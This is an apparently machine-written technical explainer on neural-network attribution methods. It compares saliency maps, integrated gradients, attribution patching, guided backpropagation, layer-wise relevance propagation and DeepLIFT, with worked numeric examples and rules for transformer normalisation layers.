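# Attribution methods that modify a neural network's computational graph, compared with saliency maps and integrated gradients

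## Gradients, attribution and what it means to change the graph

An attribution method scores how much each input or internal component of a neural network contributed to one chosen output. That output might be the number an image classifier computes for the class "dog" or a language model computes for a candidate next word. Many of these methods use derivatives, because the software that trains networks already computes them. Saliency maps and integrated gradients use the derivatives of the unmodified network. Other methods first change the rules for differentiating, the routes along which derivatives travel, or the network's own operations. These changes can correct known faults in the true derivatives, but the resulting scores may no longer describe the original network.

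The choice of method matters in practice. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

### The computational graph and the backward pass

A network's computational graph represents its operations as nodes and the values passed between them as edges. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) draws an edge between two nodes whenever the output of one is a direct input to the other. The analyst chooses what counts as a node, which can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron.

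The forward pass computes every value from input to output. The backward pass, or backpropagation, then applies the chain rule from output to input. It starts with the number 1, multiplies by the local derivative of each operation, and adds up the results wherever one value fed several later operations. Suppose h = 3x and y = h², with x = 2. The forward pass gives h = 6 and y = 36. The local derivative is 2h = 12 for the squaring step and 3 for the multiplication. Their product, 36, is the derivative of y with respect to x. A researcher can replace the 12 with another number in the software, which changes the result of the backward pass but leaves the output y at 36.

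The same derivative has a second form that is useful for attribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, consider layers that compute a weighted sum z and then put it through a nonlinear function f. Between an input xᵢ and an output S there are many routes through such a network, and the derivative is a sum over all of them:

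∂S/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths of (product of the weights on the path) × (product of the f′(z) on the path)

This holds for fully connected, convolutional, pooling and ordinary recurrent layers, but not without modification where a network multiplies two computed values, as transformers routinely do.

### One transformer block

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called its embedding. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers.

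A block begins with normalisation. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, layer normalisation turns a vector z into

((z − μ(z)) / σ(z)) ⊙ γ + β

where μ(z) and σ(z) are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of z, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Llama 2 and similar models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square.

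The normalised vectors go to several attention heads in parallel. Each head multiplies them by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every position. To update position i, the head computes attention scores by taking the dot product of query i with the key at each position up to i and dividing by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1. The head then adds up the values, weighted by these numbers, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at position i.

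After a second normalisation comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network). It multiplies by one matrix, puts each entry through a nonlinear activation function, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) writes the block with a gated MLP, a common variant that multiplies two transformed copies of its input together. The whole block is two additions:

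x_mid = x + Σ over heads of Head(Norm(x))

x_next = x_mid + MLP(Norm(x_mid))

After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one unnormalised score for each token in the vocabulary. Each component only adds to the stream, so a logit is a sum with one term per component, ignoring the final normalisation. *Weight Patching* (2026) extends this decomposition to individual MLP neurons. A component's direct effect is the part that reaches the output through the residual stream alone, and its indirect effect is the part that passes through later components.

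The local derivatives of the division by σ(z), the softmax, the activation function, and the products of two computed values (query with key, attention weight with value) depend on the prompt. For these operations, the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Additions and multiplications by fixed matrices don't have this problem because their derivatives are constant.

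### Saliency, gradient×input and integrated gradients

Ordinary-gradient methods use the network's true derivatives. The oldest of the three considered here is the saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image its class score S is approximately so, with the derivative in the place of the weight. Their score for pixel i is

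|∂S/∂xᵢ|

and for colour images they took the largest value across the colour channels. One backward pass produces the whole map. For text, where each token is a vector, the usual counterpart is the norm of the gradient with respect to that token's embedding.

The absolute value hides whether a pixel counted for the class or against it, and Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison for that reason. Gradient×input keeps the sign and brings in the size of the input:

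xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

For a token, gradient×input is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpret this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. Ancona and colleagues use a linear example that shows how it differs from the gradient alone. Two investments grow into a total capital of C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ after ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks far higher. If the investor put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, gradient×input gives 1,050 and 100, so the first ranks higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of investing one more unit of money, while gradient×input measures how much of the total each investment contributed.

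In a network with nonlinear parts, both methods depend on the slope at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the slope along a route instead. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, a reference input against which to measure contributions. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and scores input i as

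IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

The baseline should carry no signal. For images the paper uses a black picture, and for text it uses an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no actual word. It justifies the zeros on the grounds that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Other common baselines are the average input, a random training example or a blurred copy of the image, and each gives different scores. Changing the path would also change the scores. The straight line is preferred partly because it is simple and partly because of a theorem. Among methods that integrate along a single path, it is the only one that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

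Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says this property gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. For example, a score of 0.2 represents 0.2 units of output.

Integrated gradients takes more computation than a single gradient. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at m points along the line, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral to within 5% in most of their applications, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system they describe as highly nonlinear. They advise users to check that the scores add up to the right total and to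 increase m if they do not.

The same paper gives a one-line function that shows what the averaging is for. ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, and

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. Take x = 2 as the input and 0 as the baseline. At x = 2 the argument of the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU is off and its derivative is 0. The gradient of f is therefore 0, saliency is 0, and gradient×input is 2 × 0 = 0, although the input raised the output from 0 to 1. Along the line from 0 to 2 the slope of f is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and integrated gradients give 2 × ½ = 1, exactly f(2) − f(0).

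Even here, the number of points used in the approximation affects the result. If the software takes the slope at the kink to be 0, the sum is 0.9 with 20 evenly spaced points and 0.98 with 100.

Larger networks have the same problem wherever a unit saturates, meaning it reaches a flat part of its activation function. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network that outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. In the second case, a ReLU has switched off and both gradients are 0, even though the output fell because the ReLU switched off.

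### Activation patching and attribution patching

Scores for internal components need a standard to measure them against, and the usual one is an experiment on the network itself. Activation patching takes two prompts. On the clean prompt the model shows the behaviour of interest, for instance completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The reference prompt is similar but calls for a different answer ("The Colosseum is in"). The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces the activation of one component n with the value it had on the reference prompt, lets the rest of the network recompute, and measures what happens to some metric L, such as the gap between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". The effect of n is

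I(n) = L(clean run with n set to n(x_ref)) − L(clean run)

where n(x_ref) is the component's activation on the reference prompt. Patching in the opposite direction, from the clean prompt into the reference run, is also common.

Each component needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, since each neuron counts once per position. Attribution patching, which they credit to Neel Nanda, estimates all the effects at once by a first-order expansion:

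Î(n) = (n(x_ref) − n(x_clean)) · ∂L/∂n, with the derivative taken on the clean run

Attribution patching needs two forward passes to compute the activations and one backward pass to compute all the derivatives. Its formula closely resembles gradient×input, but uses the change between two prompts instead of the input's distance from zero, and it has the same weakness. For example, if the component is x in the saturating function above, equal to 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the reference prompt, patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Attribution patching multiplies a change of −2 by a slope of 0 and estimates no effect. If the two prompts are swapped, the true effect is +1, but the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2.

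Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching as a filter, ranking the components by estimated effect and then running activation patching on those at the top. This removes components with inflated estimates, but it misses any component whose estimate is wrongly near zero, because that component ranks too low to be tested. Much of the work on altered graphs aims to correct this second kind of error.

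### Three kinds of change

Alterations to the graph differ in what they change and in whether the network still computes the same output. A single method can combine several alterations.

| Change | Forward output | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced local derivatives | Unchanged | Differ from the model's own wherever the new rule differs from the true derivative |
| Separated paths | Unchanged | Add up to the model's own, unless the method drops or rescales a path |
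| Substituted forward components | Usually changes; stays the same only where the substitute matches the original | Those of the new network |

Ancona and colleagues give a general method that keeps the sum over paths but replaces the local derivative f′(z) with another function g(z). This changes the backward pass, and *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) calls such methods "modified backpropagation". In the saturating example, the true derivative of the ReLU at the input is 0. Its average slope between the baseline, where its argument is 1, and the input, where its argument is −1, is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½. Using ½ instead of 0 in a single backward pass and multiplying the result by x − x′ = 2 gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation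 Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), uses this average slope, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation uses the ratio f(z)/z.

The simplest replacement is a stop-gradient, or detach, which makes the software treat a computed value as a constant, so its derivative is zero. This suits normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues, following Kobayashi and colleagues, point out that layer normalisation becomes an affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) if the standard deviation σ(z) is treated as fixed. The forward pass still divides by the true σ(z), but the backward pass ignores how σ(z) depends on z.

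Separating the paths through a transformer starts with rewriting its computation. Standard code concatenates the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which gives the same output as a sum of independent heads, so each head can have its own gradient. They also multiply out the layers, turning a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from input to output. Ferrando and colleagues give a simplified version with two layers and one purely linear head in each, which has four routes: straight through the residual stream, through the first head only, through the second only, and through both.

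Scoring each route separately can reveal effects that cancel in the total. Consider a single residual connection, y = x − ReLU(x), at x = 3, where the output is 0. The route through the addition has derivative 1 and the route through the ReLU has derivative −1, so the ordinary gradient is 0. This is correct for the total, since setting x to 0 leaves y at 0. Multiplying each route's derivative by x gives separate scores of +3 and −3, which show that one component wrote a value and another erased it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and neurons in real models erase information this way. Attribution patching is also unreliable when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in the estimated indirect effect can make the total estimate far too small. Kramár and colleagues address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the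 absolute estimates. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass no longer computes the model's own derivatives.

The most invasive change swaps parts of the forward pass for simpler or more interpretable ones, which produces a replacement model. In the saturating example, replacing the ReLU with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + eᶻ), raises the slope at x = 2 from 0 to about 0.27, so gradient×input no longer assigns the input zero attribution. But the output also falls from 1 to about 0.69, so the derivatives are exact for a different function from the one the original network computes.

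Some substitutions leave the network's output unchanged on every input. For example, engineers can fold the learned scale and shift of a layer normalisation into the matrix that follows it. Other substitutions preserve the output only on a particular input. Freezing σ(z) in the forward pass at its value on one prompt gives a network that matches the original on that prompt but produces different outputs on others.

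### Whose graph, and faithful to what

Writers often call attribution "post hoc", meaning that it is applied after a network is trained. Ferrando and colleagues use the term for input attribution, and Sarpong and Commey use it for all the methods they survey. The term covers methods that alter the graph as well as those that don't, so integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are both post hoc. Even a replacement model with newly trained parts is post hoc, because it is meant to explain a network that has already been trained. The methods differ in whether they differentiate the model's own graph. Sundararajan and colleagues say integrated gradients has the advantage of needing "no modification to the original network", and they object that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks with identical outputs.

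Faithfulness is how well attribution scores predict the effects of interventions on the original model. Modifying the backward pass leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the altered graph would reproduce the model's output even if the backward rule replaced every local derivative with 7. The matching output is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, though people sometimes cite it as such. A replacement model's output can differ from the original's, and a mismatch is strong evidence against the scores. A match on one prompt is weaker evidence in their favor, since two functions can have the same value at a point but quite different slopes there.

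Whether the scores predict the effects of interventions is a separate question, and leaving the graph unaltered does not guarantee that they do. In the saturating example, the true gradient predicts that setting the input to 0 will not change the output, but the output drops by 1. The replaced derivative predicts this drop exactly, so the altered graph is more faithful in this case. However, the example has only one input, so it cannot test whether the method divides credit correctly among several.

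When a function has two inputs, completeness fixes the sum of their attribution scores but not how that sum is divided. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients give x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost-sharing, gives each input ½, and they call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective. Setting either input to 0 on its own lowers the output by 1. These two drops add up to 2, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, so the scores can't match both drops. With either method, the scores do add up to the drop caused by setting both inputs to 0 together. Anyone who tests attribution scores against interventions therefore has to specify which interventions they mean.

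## Replacing local derivatives in networks without attention

Researchers developed the first modified backward passes between about 2013 and 2017, mostly to explain convolutional image classifiers. These networks slide small learned filters across an image, pass the results through a ReLU, and often apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The filters compute weighted sums, whose derivatives are constant, so the early methods differ mainly in what they do at a ReLU.

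### Three rules for one ReLU

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit deep in the network, not to compute a gradient. They built a second network, called a deconvolutional network or deconvnet, that runs the first in reverse. It keeps the activation of the chosen unit and sets the rest of that layer to zero. Then it repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels: it puts each value back where max pooling found the maximum, using positions recorded in the forward pass (the "switches"), sets negative values to zero, and applies the transposed filters. Zeiler and Fergus removed negative values because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

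The deconvnet handles pooling and filters the same way ordinary backpropagation does. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it therefore departs from computing a gradient only at the ReLUs. The true derivative of a ReLU is 1 if its input in the forward pass was positive and 0 if it was negative. The deconvnet instead uses the sign of the signal coming back from the layer above.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules into guided backpropagation, which passes a signal only if the forward input and the backward signal are both positive. The paper's network had no max pooling and therefore no switches, and the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for its higher layers. The table shows what each method passes back through a single ReLU when the signal from above is 5 or −5.

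| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Positive | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, and called the result an "imputed version". They judged the new rule by how its images looked. Guided backpropagation gave sharper images than the deconvnet, even after they added max pooling to the trained network to supply the missing switches, and also on a second network that had max pooling from the start. Sharpness is weak evidence because an image can be sharp without depending much on what the network learned, and some of these methods later failed tests that randomise the network's weights. Zeiler and Fergus ran a better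 check by sliding a grey square across three test images. The activity of a feature map dropped strongly when the square covered the region highlighted in its visualisation, which supports the location of that region but not the detail within it.

Discarding negative signals also causes errors on the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Because of the minus sign in front of the ReLU, the signal reaching it from above is always −1. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both discard this signal and return 0 for every x, even at x = 0.5, where the function is still rising and its true derivative is 1. The ordinary gradient fails on this function only after it saturates. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that neither method can identify inputs that lower the output.

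### Dividing the output among the inputs

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a method that does not use derivatives. They wanted to explain a function's value at a point, and argued that its slope there has no direct relationship to that value. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units of the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. The main constraint, conservation, requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the output.

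Suppose unit j computes z_j = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + b_j, where b_j is a bias, a learned constant. The epsilon rule gives input i a share of the unit's relevance R_j in proportion to its term in that sum:

R_{i←j} = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) × R_j

If an input feeds several units, its total is the sum of the shares it receives from each. The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero, where the shares could grow without limit.

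For example, a unit with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, weights 3 and −4, and a bias of 2 has terms 6, −4 and 2, so z = 4. A ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the relevance to divide is 4. With ε = 0, the first input receives 6/4 × 4 = 6 and the second receives −4/4 × 4 = −4. These add up to 2 because the bias absorbs the other 2. With ε = 1, the denominator is 5, and the inputs receive 4.8 and −3.2. The bias now absorbs 1.6 and the stabiliser absorbs 0.8.

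In general, the inputs lose a fraction b_j/z_j of the relevance when ε is zero. This happens at every layer with biases, so the sum of the pixel scores can be quite different from the output. Bach and colleagues suggest that users who need the full total can redistribute the bias's share among the inputs. Splitting it equally in this example would give 7 and −3.

Conservation doesn't determine how to divide the relevance. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For the unit above, the rule gives 2.4 and 1.6, which add up to 4, but the second input receives positive relevance even though it lowered the output.

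The epsilon rule keeps the signs right but has trouble with large terms that nearly cancel. If two terms are 100 and −99 and the relevance is 1, the inputs receive 100 and −99, and noise of this kind can dominate a heatmap. The gamma rule, a later member of the family, reduces it by giving extra weight to positive contributions:

R_{i←j} = xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / (Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) + b_j + γb_j⁺) × R_j

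Here w⁺ equals w if w is positive and 0 otherwise, γ is a positive number that the user chooses, and the inputs are assumed to be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. With γ = 0.5, the scores of 100 and −99 shrink to about 2.9 and −1.9. The next table applies the rules to the unit with terms 6, −4 and 2. Every row adds up to 4.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Bias | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
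| Epsilon, ε = 0 | 6 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.8 | −3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 4.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ very large | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gamma rule's greater stability doesn't make it more accurate for every input. Setting x₁ to 0 would lower z to −2 and the ReLU's output from 4 to 0, so the effect of x₁ is 4. Setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output from 4 to 8, so the effect of x₂ is −4. For x₁, the gamma rule with γ = 0.5 gives 4.5, which is closer than the 6 given by the epsilon rule with ε = 0. For x₂, the gamma rule gives −2, while the epsilon rule gives the exact effect, −4. At very large γ the negative evidence disappears, much as it does in guided backpropagation.

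Bach and colleagues had already proposed another way to control the balance, the alpha-beta rule. It divides relevance among the positive terms and among the negative terms separately, then combines the two with weights α and β that add up to 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it gives the last row of the table. Practitioners often choose a different rule for each type of layer. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected classification layer of a tissue classifier and the alpha-beta rule in its convolutional layers. This makes results harder to compare, because two heatmaps produced by "relevance propagation" can follow different rules.

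### DeepLIFT's finite differences

DeepLIFT also divides up an output, but it divides the change from a baseline. The software runs the network on the baseline input and records the value of every unit, then runs it on the actual input. If a nonlinear function f receives z′ in the first run and z in the second, the rescale rule replaces its derivative with

m = (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this number a multiplier. It is the slope of the straight line between two points on the function, whereas a derivative is the slope at one of them. Multipliers combine through a chain rule like the one for derivatives, and for weighted sums they are the weights. When z is very close to z′, the software uses the true derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

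In the saturating function, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the ReLU's multiplier is 0.5, the average slope calculated earlier. The minus signs before and inside the ReLU cancel, so the multiplier for the whole function is also 0.5. The contribution of x is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

Shrikumar and colleagues use a version with two inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The ReLU's multiplier is again 0.5, so each input contributes 0.5. Setting one input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to saturate it. An experimenter who removed inputs one at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered. The two contributions add up to 1, which is how much the output falls when both inputs are set to 0.

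Finite differences also remove a jump in attribution scores at thresholds. For the function ReLU(x − 10), gradient×input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.9 and 10.1 at x = 10.1, where the output is only 0.1. As ε approaches 0, the epsilon rule gives x the same scores and assigns −10 to the bias at x = 10.1. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 assigns 0.1 to x at that point and nothing to the bias, and its score for x rises continuously from 0 above the threshold.

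These results depend on the baseline. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used an image of zeros, which matches the background. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores. In an early test in their 2016 paper, they trained a network to recognise synthetic DNA sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG, so they knew which letters should matter. In the example they show, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns and gradient×input missed GATA. This check against a known answer is more informative than a sharp-looking attribution map, although the method's inventors ran the test themselves.

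The rescale rule shares a weakness with integrated gradients. With a baseline of zeros, both give all the credit for min(x₁, x₂) to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which tracks positive and negative changes separately and averages the effect each has when added first and when added second. For inputs of 1 and 3, it gives each input ½, as the Shapley–Shubik method does.

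### One formula for the family

Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT look quite different from backpropagation on paper. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule and the rescale rule are both backpropagation with another function in place of the derivative f′(z). For the epsilon rule the proof takes a few lines. Ignore ε, and let cᵢ = Rᵢ/xᵢ be a unit's relevance divided by its activation. Unit j's activation is f(z_j), so its relevance is c_j·f(z_j). Substituting this into the epsilon rule and dividing by xᵢ gives

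cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (f(z_j)/z_j) × c_j

Backpropagation computes derivatives with the same formula, but with f′(z_j) in place of f(z_j)/z_j. Both calculations start with 1 at the output. At the input layer, multiplying cᵢ by xᵢ converts it back to relevance. The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Used at each nonlinearity | Result multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | f′(z) | x |
| Epsilon rule | f(z)/z | x |
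| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z′))/(z − z′) | x − x′ |
| Integrated gradients | f′(z), averaging the whole gradient along the path | x − x′ |

For a ReLU, the epsilon rule's replacement derivative, f(z)/z, is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the true derivative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the epsilon rule is therefore equivalent to gradient×input, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016. It leaves the gradient computation in these networks unchanged and has the same saturation problem.

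The epsilon rule matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same scores, because scaling the input up from zero scales every z by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays constant. In a linear model, all four methods give the same scores if the baseline is zero.

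The ratio f(z)/z can also be far from the slope it replaces. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero, has a slope of about 0.25, but f(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful scores in networks with sigmoid or softplus units because it assigned most of the relevance to a few inputs. DeepLIFT avoids this by subtracting the baseline values from f(z) and z before dividing.

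Some altered rules do not fit the formula. The gamma rule changes the weights as well as the derivatives. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation depend on the sign of the backward signal. That signal is a total over many paths, so their results are not sums of independent terms, one for each path.

### One altered pass or many true ones

DeepLIFT needs a forward pass on the baseline, a forward pass on the input and one backward pass. The epsilon rule doesn't need the baseline pass. Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at each point on the path, typically at 20 to 300 points. DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule therefore take less compute, but they may be less accurate.

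With one layer of nonlinearities, DeepLIFT gives up nothing. Each z moves in a straight line as the input does, so the average of f′(z) along the path is exactly the rescale multiplier. With two layers the methods can differ, because DeepLIFT multiplies averages together while integrated gradients average the products. Consider

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1)

at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zeros. The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the path, both derivatives are 0 for the first two-thirds and 1 for the last third, so integrated gradients give 2 × ⅓ = ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂. In DeepLIFT, the argument of each ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so both multipliers are ½. The score is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½ for x₁ and 1 × ½ = ½ for x₂. Gradient×input gives 2 and 1, three times the actual change.

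Both splits add up to 1, so completeness can't be used to choose between them. Setting either input to zero takes the output to 0, which favours the equal split here, but it's easy to construct examples that favour the other method. The methods also differ in their errors. Integrated gradients approach a definite answer as the number of points grows, and if the total is wrong, the user knows to add more. DeepLIFT's total is exact from the start in networks made of weighted sums and one-input nonlinearities, so the user can't judge the split by checking the total, and more computation won't improve the split.

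Ancona and colleagues tested attribution methods on image and text classifiers by setting random groups of inputs to zero and correlating the change in output with the sum of the group's scores. They used groups of many sizes. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients behaved very similarly in most of these networks, which supports using DeepLIFT as a faster substitute. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of an effect wrong, so agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is faithful.

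The substitution failed in an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply one computed value by another. Ancona and colleagues explain the failure with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2 the output is 4. If the software uses the rescale rule for the ReLUs but the true derivative for the product, each input gets a score of 4, so the total is 8, twice what it should be. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper had given a rule for products that prevents this by multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's baseline and actual values. The scores are then 2 and 2, which add up to the output of 4.

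Altering the derivatives takes little code. Ancona and colleagues implement the epsilon rule in TensorFlow, a library for training networks, with a five-line function that multiplies the incoming gradient by the ratio of a nonlinearity's output to its input. TensorFlow uses this function in place of the true derivative. Facebook Research's *Attribution*, a documentation page for the TorchRay library, describes a similar mechanism for PyTorch and calls the results "pseudo-gradients". It also warns that TorchRay applies ordinary backpropagation to new types of layer, which may be inappropriate for the method. The software still returns a score for every input, so a user may not notice that part of the network followed a different rule.

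## Rules for normalisation, activations and products in transformers

The rules for image classifiers mostly cover weighted sums and nonlinear functions of a single number. Transformers also divide by a quantity computed from the input and multiply computed values together. For both operations, gradient×input scores don't add up to the output. Researchers fix this by holding part of the operation constant in the backward pass.

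Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the size of the error. If multiplying all the inputs by any positive number c multiplies the output by cᵏ, the gradient×input scores add up to k times the output. A weighted sum without a bias and a ReLU both have k = 1, so their scores add up to the output, as they should. Normalisation has k = 0, so its scores add up to zero. A product of two inputs has k = 2, so its scores add up to twice the output.

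### Why the scores cancel at normalisation

Rescaling the input of RMSNorm doesn't change its output, because the root mean square in the denominator grows by the same factor as the numerator. For any one output y, y(cx) = y(x) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ = 0

The left side is the sum of the gradient×input scores, so the scores add up to zero whatever the value of y.

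For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of r = √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.536, and the first output is y₁ = 3/3.536 ≈ 0.849. Its derivatives are

∂y₁/∂x₁ = 1/r − x₁²/(2r³) ≈ 0.181

∂y₁/∂x₂ = −x₁x₂/(2r³) ≈ −0.136

Multiplying these by 3 and 4 gives scores of +0.543 and −0.543. The second input doesn't appear in the numerator of y₁, but it gets a negative score because increasing it would increase r, which would shrink y₁.

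Real normalisation layers add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. (This stabiliser is separate from the ε in the epsilon rule.) The cancellation is then slightly incomplete. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that for layer normalisation, leaving aside its learned scale and shift,

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var(x)/(ε + Var(x))) × Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

where R is the gradient×input score and Var(x) is the variance of the inputs. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total gets through. They call this "relevance collapse".

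Residual connections let some of the relevance bypass the normalisation inside a block, but nothing bypasses the final normalisation before the unembedding matrix. At the input to this final normalisation, the gradient×input scores for any logit add up to almost zero, even if the logit is large. BERT normalises after each residual addition instead of at the start of each block, so no relevance can bypass any of its normalisations, and the total collapses at each one.

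### Holding the scale constant

Ali and colleagues fix this by applying a stop-gradient to the denominator, so RMSNorm becomes multiplication by a fixed number, 1/r, in the backward pass. In the example, the first input gets 3 × 0.283 = 0.849 and the second gets 0, so the scores add up to the output.

Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, and Ali and colleagues leave that step in the backward pass because it is already linear. For the vector (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.16, so the third output is (6 − 3)/2.16 ≈ 1.389. With the standard deviation held constant, the three inputs receive relevance scores of −0.154, −0.309 and 1.852, which add up to 1.389. The first two scores are negative because those inputs raise the mean. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses a cruder approximation that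 passes each output's relevance straight to the input in the same position. For RMSNorm this is the same as holding the scale constant. For layer normalisation it also ignores the mean, so the third input would receive the whole 1.389.

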